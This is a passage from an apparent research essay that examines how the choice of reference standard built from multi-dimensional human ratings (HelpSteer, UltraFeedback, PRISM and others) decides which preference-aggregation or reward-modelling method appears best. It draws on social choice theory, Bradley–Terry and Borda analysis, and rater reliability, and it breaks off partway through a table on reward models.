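# Using multi-dimensional human ratings as ground truth for evaluating preference aggregation methods

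## Rating datasets, aggregation methods and reference standards

Developers use human judgements of large language models' responses to train and test the models. The simplest judgement is a choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt. In more detailed datasets, raters score each response separately on several qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence, often on a five-point scale. Each of these scores is a dimension rating, while a single score for the whole response is an overall rating.

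Raters may disagree about a response, or a response may be correct but rambling, and the developer still needs one number to train on. An aggregation method is the rule or trained model that produces this number, and it can be anything from a plain average to a neural network. Researchers who want to know which methods work best need something to compare them with. Dimension ratings are an obvious candidate because they carry more detail than a choice between two responses. The researcher computes a score from the ratings, treats it as correct, and ranks the aggregation methods by how closely they match it. This score is the reference standard, usually called "ground truth" in machine learning.

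In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had ten LLM judges (language models prompted to rate or compare responses) score the answers in 2,000 samples from a public dataset, each judge on a different quality. They then defined a "true" preference score for each answer and compared ways of predicting it from the ten judges' scores. A small neural network explained 57.8% of the variation in the true score, the plain average of the ten judges explained 49.8%, and the best single judge explained 35.3%.

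The ranking depends on which score is treated as true. Here the true score came from a language model playing fourteen personas, including a child, a professor and a CEO, with one persona drawn at random for each answer. Changing only the reference standard, to the average of all fourteen personas, raised the figure for one type of aggregator, a sum of smooth curves with one curve per judge, from 57.5% to 69.5%.

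### Combining raters and combining dimensions

Two separate jobs hide behind the word "aggregation". Suppose several raters have each scored a response on several dimensions. Somebody has to combine the raters, which means reducing their various scores for correctness to one score for correctness. Somebody also has to combine the dimensions, which means reducing the score for correctness, the score for coherence and the rest to one verdict. A common way to do both at once is the composite

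u = Σₖ wₖ · mₖ

where mₖ is the mean rating on dimension k and wₖ is the weight that the researcher gives to that dimension. The mean combines the raters, and the weights combine the dimensions.

An invented example shows why combining raters' scores should be kept separate from weighting dimensions. Three raters score two responses for correctness from 0 to 4. Response A gets 4, 4 and 1, and response B gets 3, 3 and 4. B has the higher mean (3.33 against 3) but A has the higher median (4 against 3), so the ranking depends on how to treat a dissenting rater. Now suppose all three raters also give A a 3 and B a 2 for coherence. Using means, A wins 3 to 2.67 if the two dimensions have equal weight, but B wins 3.2 to 3 if correctness gets nine tenths of the weight. Choosing between these weights requires a judgment about what matters in a response, which adding more raters will not settle.

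Some published studies combine dimensions, and others combine raters. The *UltraFeedback* dataset averages scores on four dimensions into one. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) combines raters by having language models rank one another's answers and merging the rankings with voting rules. One of these rules, Kemeny–Young, picks the ranking with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the individual rankings, and it came closest to the human rankings used as the reference standard. Sprejer and colleagues use ten judges, but each scores a different quality, so weighing the judges against each other mostly means combining dimensions.

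Some human evaluations combine dimensions and raters without recording the two steps separately. In the evaluation for *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk saw two answers and a pair of weights for helpfulness and verbosity, (0.7071, 0.7071), and chose the answer that fitted those weights better. Each worker earned one cent per comparison, and the majority vote of three workers decided the result. Because workers weighed the dimensions in their heads, it was impossible to tell from the votes alone whether two workers who disagreed had judged the answers differently or weighted the dimensions differently.

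### Preferences and reward models

Much of the training data in this field consists of pairwise preferences, that is, raters' choices of the better of two responses to the same prompt. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

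A reward model learns from human judgements to score responses. In the Bradley–Terry recipe, the difference between two responses' scores determines the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Since only the difference matters, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a given prompt changes nothing. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that such scores can therefore only compare responses to the same prompt. Their own reward model instead outputs five numbers for each response, one per dimension, and training minimises the squared error between those numbers and the human ratings.

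Where raters disagree, Bradley–Terry training is an aggregation method as well as a statistical technique for recovering a score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) proves that, under idealised conditions, it ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is here the probability that the population of raters prefers it to an alternative drawn at random. This rule favours a compromise that no group of raters strongly objects to over a response with a narrower majority behind it, and it ranks polarising responses lower. Anyone who trains a reward model on preferences and then uses its scores as the reference standard has therefore already chosen a voting rule.

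### Measures of match

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a close match, and the usual measures reward different things.

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a method's scores follow a linear relationship with the reference standard. It ignores scale, so a method that halves every reference score still has a perfect correlation. R squared is stricter when researchers calculate it directly from the unadjusted scores. It compares the method's squared errors with those from guessing the average every time. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Researchers also use R squared to describe ratings. For example, in *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear regression and found that four dimension ratings together account for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness scores.

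Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the method gives the higher score to the response that the reference standard prefers. Random guessing gets about half of them right. RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, has this form, with 2,985 tasks, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The measure ignores the margin, so a near-tie counts as much as an obvious case, and a real tie has no right answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) excludes ties, which made up 26.32% of the annotations in its data, from both training and testing, so its accuracy scores don't reflect how a method handles them.

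Another measure is the mean rating of the set a method selects, such as the best of several responses to each prompt or the best third of a dataset. This suits a developer who only cares about the best responses. Ranking the bad responses in the wrong order doesn't change this mean, although it would lower the method's correlation with the ratings.

### What the human datasets contain

NVIDIA published HelpSteer in 2023. Its raters worked through Scale AI, a data vendor, and had to pass a course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. They scored each response on five dimensions without comparing it with other responses to the same prompt. Only one rater scored each response, so there are no scores to combine across raters.

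Higher scores are better for correctness (the response includes all the pertinent facts without errors) and coherence (it is consistent and clear), but not necessarily for complexity or verbosity. Complexity is the intellectual depth of the response, ranging from what anyone with basic command of the language could write to what takes an expert, and verbosity is the amount of detail. A 4 for verbosity may suit a question about the causes of a war but be wrong for a yes-or-no question. A composite that puts positive weight on all five dimensions will therefore reward padding. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* by averaging only helpfulness, correctness and coherence into their measure of quality. In contrast, when Wang and colleagues trained a model to write responses with requested scores on these dimensions, they requested a 4 on all five by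 default. The instructions for the Mechanical Turk workers mentioned above defined verbosity differently, as how *appropriate* the length and detail were, so a higher score is better on that scale.

The HelpSteer paper describes helpfulness as *overall* helpfulness and treats the other four dimensions as helping to explain it, so a composite that includes helpfulness mixes an overall rating with ratings of individual dimensions.

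A year later, for HelpSteer2, the same team raised the number of raters to at least three per response and, to improve calibration, had each rater score the two responses to a prompt one after the other. If the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, the team added two more raters. It then kept the three ratings that agreed most closely and removed the prompts where these still differed by more than two points. Overall, it discarded about half of the ratings it had collected. A reference standard built on the published version therefore omits much of the original disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later released the individual ratings, including those for the prompts that the published version leaves out.

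The newest dataset in the family, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), returns to comparisons, with raters stating which of two responses is better and by how much. It has 40,476 samples, and specialists annotated the ones that cover science and engineering, involve code, or are in languages other than English. Raters at the vendor for the multilingual part hedged more than those at Scale AI, who handled the rest, and the researchers suspect that the vendors train their staff differently.

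MultiPref also records comparisons, with separate judgments for helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference. Because it gives a winner on each dimension rather than a score, the composite formula above does not apply to it directly. Two of the four raters for each pair have a graduate degree in the relevant field, and the other two are ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* uses the majority vote on overall preference as the reference standard for testing, and the judgment of one randomly drawn rater per pair for training.

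*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) was designed to record differences between people. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, wrote their own prompts and rated up to four responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. They rated individual dimensions only after the conversation, and only for the model they had scored highest, so these ratings cannot be used to explain why the other responses scored lower. Participants rated their own conversations, so there is no second person's rating of the same response to average with theirs.

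By contrast, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 items on one dimension, harm, so it has many raters per item but no other dimensions to combine with it. The items are prompts rather than responses, partly because safety filters usually act on prompts.

| Dataset | Who judged | Dimensions | Form of judgement | Judgements per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | about 200 people in the US | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity | score, 0–4 | 1 per response |
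| HelpSteer2 | about 1,000 people in the US | the same five | score, 0–4 | at least 3 per response (average 3.41) |
| MultiPref | 227 people, experts and crowdworkers | helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness | choice between two responses | 4 per pair |
| PRISM | 1,500 people | several, including factuality, fluency, creativity and safety | hidden slider; dimensions for the top-rated model only | 1 per response |
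| PluriHarms | 100 people | harm | score, 0–100 | 100 per prompt |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness | score, 1–5 | one set of scores per response |

### Ratings that no person gave

Unlike the other rows of the table, the last contains scores from an LLM judge, and Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) are open about this. For *UltraFeedback*, they collected four responses to each of 63,967 instructions from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, score them on four dimensions. GPT-4 saw all four responses to an instruction together, with a written description of each score level, and had to explain every score. They then averaged the four dimension scores into a single reward.

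Some descriptions of UltraFeedback could lead a reader who skims them to think that people produced its scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page, an entry in a database of AI measurements, lists the dataset under "Human Preference & Alignment", though it states that the ratings are GPT-4's. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) opens with the cost of collecting human preference data, but its main experiment uses UltraFeedback's labels, which it correctly attributes to GPT-4. It repeats the experiment on a second dataset with human labels.

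Recent work relies quite heavily on such model-made ratings. In *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2026) aim to warn users about incorrect responses, with a statistical limit on how often the warning fails. In part of their experiments, a response counts as correct if GPT-4 gave it at least a 4 for both helpfulness and instruction-following. In another part, it needs a 5 for both honesty and truthfulness. They claim only that users want responses with certain properties and that a threshold on the ratings expresses this. The limit therefore holds relative to the ratings. If GPT-4 gave a false answer a 5 for both honesty and truthfulness, that answer counts as correct under the second definition, and the guarantee still holds. To estimate correctness, they use a reward model that Cui and colleagues trained partly on these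 same GPT-4 scores, so it has an advantage in predicting them.

In the self-evaluation study, Zhang and colleagues train a small model to predict the scores that GPT-5.4 will give its own answers on the five HelpSteer2 dimensions. The improvement persisted when two other judges did the scoring, so they conclude that the model has learned a transferable notion of quality rather than one judge's preferences. They may be right, but judges that are all language models could also share tendencies that a check against another model would not reveal. Sprejer and colleagues describe their work as approximating human preferences, although their target scores came from personas. They justify this by citing earlier findings that AI feedback can substitute for human labels.

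### Three views of what the ratings are

Behind these choices lie different ideas about what a dimension rating is in the first place.

Some researchers treat a rating as a measure of quality that contains some error. Cui and colleagues hold that splitting one vague judgement into four defined ones makes the assessment more precise. As evidence, they report that a reward model trained only on the averaged GPT-4 scores picked the response people preferred in 66.8% of cases, averaged over four human datasets, which beat the other open reward models they tested. Wang and colleagues treat human ratings in a similar way in building HelpSteer2. They regard disagreement between raters as mostly noise that will confuse the model, and try to reduce it by writing clearer guidelines, using more raters and removing outliers. They accept that some disagreement reflects honest differences in taste, which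 is one reason they tolerate a gap of two points. This approach is sensible if there is a true level of correctness to find.

Others accept that ratings can measure quality but want proof first. The HelpSteer paper (Wang et al., 2023) argues that GPT-4's scores are difficult to trust because its biases as a rater are unclear, especially where no human has validated the results. Proof would have to cover both reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that would recur with other raters or on another occasion. Validity is the degree to which a rating measures the quality it is named after. If raters all give long answers a high score for correctness, their ratings will be reliable but not valid. The paper's argument is about machine ratings, but it applies equally to human ones. HelpSteer's own safeguards (an entrance test and at least two human reviews of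 every annotation) show that the raters followed the guidelines, but only an outside check can establish whether a response rated 4 for correctness is in fact correct.

A third group doubts that there is a single truth to measure. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good response, because they wanted each person to apply their own standard. They accept that a hidden slider adds noise and that one person's 70 is hard to compare with another's. Li and colleagues call disagreement about harm a critical signal and object to averaging it away. Zhang and colleagues, in *Diverging Preferences*, reach a similar position from ordinary chat data. In their analysis, more than three quarters of the disagreements involve matters such as verbosity, complexity or a prompt that can be read in two ways. If they are right, the mean of three ratings does not estimate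 anything that all the raters were trying to report. They propose reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each response, so that a split among raters stays visible.

It may be a mistake to apply just one of these views to a whole dataset. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how much various properties of a language model matter. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little spread. Whether the model should reflect the participant's own values averaged 54, with answers scattered over the whole scale. Raters could well make errors in judging correctness but simply differ on the right amount of detail, and HelpSteer2 stores ratings of both as numbers from 0 to 4.

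## Theory: how the choice of reference decides which method wins

Dimension ratings do not rank responses until someone decides how to combine the dimensions. Suppose three responses to the same prompt have these scores from 0 to 4 on three dimensions, where higher is always better:

A = (4, 3, 0), B = (3, 1, 4), C = (2, 2, 2)

Assume the raters made no errors. B has the highest mean. C has the highest minimum, so it suits a developer who wants no response to fail badly on any dimension. A wins if each dimension counts as one vote, because it beats each of B and C on two of the three dimensions.

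| Rule | A | B | C | Winner | Winner after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.33 | 2.67 | 2 | B | C |
| Product of the scores | 0 | 12 | 8 | B | C |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 2 | C | C |
| Head-to-head votes won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A | A |

The last column shows what happens if the numbers on the scale change. Raters choose between five steps, and the designer of the scale decides the number for each step. Suppose the designer labels the steps 0, 1, 3, 3.5 and 4 instead of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The order of the steps and the raters' choices stay the same, but C moves from last place to first under the mean, with 3 against 2.83 for B and 2.5 for A. The minimum and the vote use only the order of the steps, so their winners don't change.

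If a researcher uses the mean as the reference standard and then tests these four rules as aggregation methods, the mean will be best, just as the minimum will be best if it is the reference standard. Real comparisons are rarely this circular, but they still favor a method that resembles the researcher's composite.

### Arrow's theorem with dimensions as voters

It would be convenient if one rule were clearly right. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule for combining rankings meets five modest-looking conditions. He was thinking of voters, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes how later writers put criteria in their place. For dimensions, the conditions are:

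- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings (unrestricted domain).
- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
- A response that is better than another on every dimension ranks above it (weak Pareto).
- No single dimension always gets its way (non-dictatorship).
- The order of two responses depends only on how each dimension ranks those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

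With more than two responses, no rule meets all five, and the familiar rules each give up at least one.

Voting by dimension can produce cycles. If X is rated (4, 2, 3), Y is rated (3, 4, 2) and Z is rated (2, 3, 4), then X beats Y on two dimensions, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. The vote therefore produces no ranking that could serve as a reference standard.

The Borda count avoids cycles but violates independence. In its classic form, each dimension gives no points to its lowest-ranked response, one point to the next, and so on. A gets 4 points, B gets 3 and C gets 2. If we add two paraphrases of B, each slightly worse than B on every dimension, B overtakes A by 9 points to 8, although the scores of A and B on each dimension have not changed.

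It is less clear that all five conditions make sense for dimensions. A dictator is objectionable among voters, but a developer may reasonably want correctness to override every other dimension in answers about drug doses. The philosopher Susan Hurley, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, questioned the first condition for moral values. She argued that a person can change how they rank the alternatives, but a value ranks them in only one way, so a rule for weighing values need not handle every combination of rankings. I think this objection is weaker for a reference standard, because the same composite has to work on thousands of prompts, across which the dimensions will conflict in different ways.

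The theorem would also matter less if the awkward combinations never came up in practice. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies this idea to benchmarks, with metrics such as accuracy and fairness as the voters and models as the alternatives. It looks for structure in the data that makes a consistent ranking possible. The classic example is single-peakedness. Suppose the responses to a prompt differ mainly in length, and each dimension has an ideal length, with scores falling steadily on either side of it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that head-to-head votes then always produce a ranking if the number of dimensions is odd. Researchers can check their ratings for cycles before adopting a vote as the reference standard.

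### What a common scale has to mean

Ratings contain more information than rankings, which offers a way around Arrow's theorem. Scores of 4 and 3 put two responses in the same order as scores of 4 and 0, but the lower-rated response is much worse with a score of 0. Ranking alternatives by their median grade is one rule that uses this extra information. With an odd number of voters, it meets all five of Arrow's conditions, adapted to grades.

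This works only if the grades mean the same thing to everyone. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed the approach, require voters to share a "common language" of grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if voters can have very different thresholds for awarding a 3, their grades carry no more information than their rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies again.

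How comparable the dimensions must be depends on the rule. The minimum and the median need comparable levels, meaning that a 2 for correctness must be as good as a 2 for coherence. Suppose a more lenient scale for the second dimension turns scores of 1, 2 and 3 into 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Each dimension still ranks A, B and C as before, but B's lowest score is now 2.5 while C's is still 2, so the minimum picks B instead of C.

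Using the mean requires differences to be comparable across dimensions, so that one extra point for correctness is worth a fixed number of extra points for coherence, wherever on the two scales those points fall. Amartya Sen proved a related result about people, which is that knowing how strongly each person prefers one alternative to another does not avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem if those strengths cannot be compared between people.

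Scoring every dimension from 0 to 4 establishes neither kind of comparability. UltraFeedback's written description of each score level helps a judge apply one dimension consistently, but someone still has to decide whether a minor factual error is as bad as a confusing paragraph. The problem is more obvious with HelpSteer's verbosity scale, where a 4 may mean too much detail.

### When adding up the dimensions is justified

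Decision analysts have studied when a sum can represent someone's preferences. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the standard treatment in their 1976 textbook on decisions with several objectives. The general additive form is

V = Σₖ vₖ(xₖ)

where xₖ is the score on dimension k and vₖ is a curve that gives the worth of each score. A weighted mean is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Relabelling the scale amounts to choosing a different curve.

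With three or more dimensions and some technical assumptions, the additive form fits if and only if the dimensions are mutually preferentially independent. This means that how a person trades off any group of dimensions against one another does not depend on the scores for the rest.

Some plausible preferences break this condition. Suppose response A scores 3 for coherence and 3 for detail, and response B scores 4 for coherence and 1 for detail. A user might prefer A when both are correct, because it is more detailed, but B when both are wrong, because it contains less false material to read. The first preference requires v(coherence 3) + v(detail 3) to be greater than v(coherence 4) + v(detail 1), and the second requires it to be smaller. No weights or curves can satisfy both. A researcher can still estimate weights from people's overall choices, but they will be a compromise between two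 different trade-offs.

The condition also concerns only one person's preferences. Even if every user's preferences are additive, building a composite for all of them requires deciding whose weights to use.

### Why Harsanyi's argument does not carry over

John Harsanyi's famous argument for adding up utilities is about combining the utilities of different people. He proved in 1955 that a social preference must take the form of a weighted sum of individual utilities if it satisfies Pareto indifference and the axioms of expected utility, which govern rational choice between gambles. Pareto indifference means that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use this result to justify a weighted sum in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) also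 cite Harsanyi in *The Sign Estimator*, where they take the average utility of a population as their target.

Harsanyi's utilities get their meaning from people's preferences between gambles. A rating of 4 for correctness is not a utility in this sense, because correctness has no preferences. Pareto indifference is plausible for people because it is hard to see what could make one prospect better for society if it is no better for anyone in it. The condition needs a separate defence for dimensions, because they have no welfare of their own.

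A weighted sum of the scores can miss differences that matter to users. For example, one model's responses might score 4 for both correctness and coherence half the time and 0 for both the other half, while another model alternates between responses that are correct but incoherent (4, 0) and coherent but incorrect (0, 4). Each model averages 2 on each dimension, so they tie under any weighted sum of the scores. But a user who needs responses to be both correct and coherent gets a useful one from the first model half the time and never gets one from the second.

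Harsanyi's theorem therefore does not by itself support combining dimensions into a composite score. It also gives only limited support to averaging different raters' scores, because a rating from 0 to 4 does not show how a rater would choose between gambles, and the theorem does not determine how much weight each rater should get.

### Fitted reward models and the Borda count

Many aggregation methods learn from pairwise preferences, without ratings. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse what such methods learn when the data has "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. Examples are the rater's identity and, if the developer pools comparisons made on several dimensions, the dimension on which the rater judged.

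Suppose each comparison between A, B and C uses one of the three dimensions, drawn at random. A beats B, A beats C and B beats C, each two thirds of the time. The average win rates against the other two responses are 67% for A, 50% for B and 33% for C. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to unlimited data of this kind gives them scores of about 0.47, 0 and −0.47, so it ranks A first, although B has the highest mean rating.

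This is again the Borda ranking, because making the observed choices as probable as possible also makes each response's average predicted win rate equal its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses by how often they win. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show how the Borda count differs from mean utility. Mean utility averages the raters' utilities for a response. The Borda count first converts each rater's utility into a percentile among all the candidate responses and then averages the percentiles, which reduces the influence of strong preferences. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about the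 Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, while a minority would benefit greatly from the information. Mean utility therefore favours including it, whereas the Borda count favours leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not conclude that the mean is always better, because a rule that gives full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The two rankings match if raters' deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. This condition roughly holds if disagreement is just noise, but fails if some responses are polarising and others are not. In general, no algorithm is guaranteed to recover the mean-utility ranking from comparisons, even with unlimited data, but least-squares regression on the utilities themselves recovers the mean.

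A reward model fitted to comparisons can therefore lose to a regression on ratings simply because the researcher chose the mean as the reference. This could happen even if the ratings had no error and neither method shared data with the reference. The reward model would estimate its own target correctly, but the researcher would compare it with a different one.

In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users gain 1 unit of utility from an option compared with the alternative, and the other 30% lose 4. Average utility falls by half a unit. But if users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, the option wins about 52% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher than the alternative. It would still do so if the minority lost 400 units.

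Their remedy, the sign estimator, fits only the direction of each choice and ignores the model's confidence. It recovers the mean-utility ranking if utilities are spread symmetrically around their mean. The 70–30 case isn't symmetric, and the sign estimator would also choose the majority's option there. In simulations with digital twins of real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's mean preferences from 12% to 8%. That is an improvement if mean utility is the right target. If Borda scores were the reference, the conventional method would have the advantage, because in the ideal case it ranks options exactly by Borda score.

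Pooling dimensions has the same effect on real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which half of the comparisons concern helpfulness and half harmlessness. They tested each model on held-out helpfulness comparisons and on pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm.

| Training data | Agreement with helpfulness choices | Harmful response preferred |
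|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both, pooled | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The helpfulness model wins on the first measure and the harmlessness model on the second. Whether the pooled model is a good compromise depends on how much helpfulness a developer would give up to avoid harm, which the comparisons do not record.

Small decisions about the data can also change the voting rule. Some developers replace the raters' individual choices with the majority's choice before training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head majorities they win, regardless of the margins.

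Sometimes no set of scores fits the comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes a cycle in which each of three responses beats the next with probability two thirds, as X, Y and Z would if each comparison used a random dimension. To match these probabilities, X's score would have to be 0.69 above Y's, Y's 0.69 above Z's, and Z's 0.69 above X's, which is impossible. If the reference standard is the majority choice in each pair, any method that gives each response a single score will get at least one of the three pairs wrong. A limit on accuracy may therefore come from the reference rather than the methods.

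### Rival measures of welfare

Mean utility, which economists call utilitarian welfare, is only one way to judge an outcome for a group. Nash welfare is the product of people's utilities, and egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off person. The mean, product and minimum in the first table are the same three functions applied to dimensions instead of people.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) treats all three as possible objectives and describes the choice between them as normative. In its example, half of the population gives three options utilities of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons produce a three-way tie. Zhong and colleagues record which group made each choice, so they can estimate each group's utilities separately and pick the middle option by Nash or egalitarian welfare. But utilitarian welfare still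 gives a three-way tie, because every option averages ½. A test with a utilitarian reference standard would therefore show no benefit from picking the middle option.

These functions also depend on how the utilities are scaled. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that doubling one person's rewards can change which policy has the highest total, even though that person's favourite stays the same. Nash welfare avoids this problem but is sensitive to the zero point. On the 0–4 scale, a mediocre response with scores of (1, 1, 1) has a product of 1 and beats A, whose product is 0. If the designer numbers the same steps from 1 to 5, A wins by 20 to 8. HelpSteer uses the 0–4 scale and UltraFeedback uses 1–5.

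Alamdari and colleagues prefer rules based on rankings, such as the Borda count, because their results do not change when somebody's utilities are rescaled. However, these rules ignore how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues combine aims by deriving ways to maximise total utility while limiting the harm to any individual or group. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case.

Arguments for a welfare function do not automatically apply to rating dimensions. Concern for the worst-off person is a matter of fairness, but fairness gives no reason to prioritize a low-scoring dimension such as coherence. Using the minimum across dimensions would need a practical justification, for example that one serious flaw makes a response useless.

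### Evaluation by axioms

Another approach uses no ratings. Researchers state the properties, or axioms, that a good aggregation method should have, then prove that a method has them or look for a counterexample. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) describe such axioms as an "audit vocabulary" for learned systems.

Robustness to clones is a useful example because language models readily produce many versions of the same answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* requires that when a researcher adds a near-duplicate of a response, the two receive nearly the same reward and the rewards of unrelated responses barely change. The Borda count fails this test, as the paraphrases of B showed, and Bradley–Terry training can fail in the same way. A researcher can detect these failures without knowing which response is best.

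Often, though, several methods satisfy the same axioms. The minimum and the median both meet the version of Arrow's conditions for grades, at least when the number of dimensions is odd. Yet the minimum ranks C first, while the median ranks it last, behind a tie between A and B. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove, for a setting with linear utilities, that following one person chosen at random is both strategyproof (nobody gains by misreporting their preferences) and unanimous (it gives people what they want when they all agree). Few developers would accept it as the best method for those reasons alone.

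Other lists of axioms rule out every method. Somebody then has to decide which property to give up, and this is as much a value judgement as choosing weights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most theorists now study these trade-offs rather than treating Arrow's result as the end of the inquiry. Axiomatic guarantees also usually concern the worst case and ignore what real data looks like, as An and Du note, so a method may violate an axiom only on combinations of preferences that almost never occur.

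Axioms designed for combining people's votes may also be wrong for combining dimensions. Treating all voters alike is fair in an election, but there is no reason for verbosity to count as much as correctness. Strategyproofness matters for raters because they may exaggerate, but it is irrelevant to dimensions because they are not agents with a vote to misreport.

Finally, axioms do not test whether the judgements are true. If every rater mistakenly prefers a false answer to a true one, the weak Pareto condition requires the aggregation method to rank the false answer higher.

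## Re-analysis of rating data: how far raters agree

A researcher who has chosen a composite still needs ratings to compute it, and two people often score the same response differently on the same dimension. The harm from rating errors depends less on their size than on whether they are related to the methods being compared.

### What rating errors do to a comparison

Write the reference score of a response as

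R = T + E

where T is the average score that the response would get from an unlimited number of similar raters, and E is the error from asking only a few. The reliability of R, written ρ, is the share of its variance that comes from T:

ρ = var(T) / var(R)

Let M be the output of an aggregation method. Its covariance with the reference (a correlation before division by the two standard deviations) has two parts:

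cov(M, R) = cov(M, T) + cov(M, E)

If the errors are independent of the method's output, the second part is zero on average. Dividing by the standard deviations of M and R then gives

corr(M, R) = corr(M, T) × √ρ

The factor √ρ is the same for every method, so it shrinks all the correlations proportionally and leaves their expected order unchanged. With a reliability of 0.73, the factor is about 0.85. True correlations of 0.80 and 0.70 appear as about 0.68 and 0.60, and a perfect method gets only 0.85. The observed gap between the two methods is slightly narrower than the true gap, so it takes more responses to be sure which is better.

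This is a good argument for using noisy ratings as a reference standard, but it only concerns agreement with T. Any bias that nearly all raters share, such as a preference for long answers, is part of T, so a method with the same bias gets an inflated correlation no matter how many raters there are.

Pairwise accuracy needs a stricter condition. Suppose the reference names the wrong winner in 20% of pairs, chosen at random. A method with a true accuracy of 90% then scores 74%, and one with 80% scores 68%, so the more accurate method still scores higher. But raters are more likely to go wrong on close pairs. Suppose instead that half of the pairs are easy and half are close, and that the reference is right on every easy pair but wrong on 40% of the close ones. Method X gets all the easy pairs and 60% of the close ones right, while method Y gets 90% of the easy pairs and 80% of the close ones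 right. Y is more accurate overall (85% against 80%), but X scores higher against the reference (76% against 73%), because correct answers on close pairs often count as mistakes.

### When a method shares the reference's errors

The formula fails if the method uses the same ratings as the reference, because cov(M, E) is then no longer zero. Suppose three raters, each with a reliability of 0.48, score every response. Method A copies the first rater's scores. Method B is a reward model that does not use these ratings.

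| Method | Correlation with T | With the mean of all three raters | With the mean of raters 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (copies rater 1) | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| B (separate reward model) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

B is the better method, but A scores much higher when the reference is the mean of all three raters, because that mean includes A's errors. Against this reference, averaging the same three raters would score 1.00, while a method that reproduced T exactly would score 0.86.

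The remedy is to split the raters, giving some raters' scores to the method and using the others' as the reference. This restores the right order (last column), but it makes the reference less reliable (0.65 instead of 0.73) and gives the method fewer scores. Researchers can recover some of the loss by rotating raters through the reference and averaging the results.

Splitting the raters requires individual ratings, which HelpSteer2 did not originally include. It is impossible for HelpSteer and PRISM, where each response has only one rater. For HelpSteer2, splitting all the raters is better than splitting only the three whose scores went into the published average. Where a response had five raters, those three were the ones whose scores were closest to each other, so they tend to err in the same direction.

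Trained methods can share a reference's errors in a less direct way. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of reward models as tools for selecting training data, lists the documented training data of six reward models and reports how well each model's scores match the order of the helpfulness ratings in the HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 validation sets.

| Reward model | Documented training on either dataset | Rank correlation, HelpSteer | Rank correlation, HelpSteer2 |
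|---|---|---|---|
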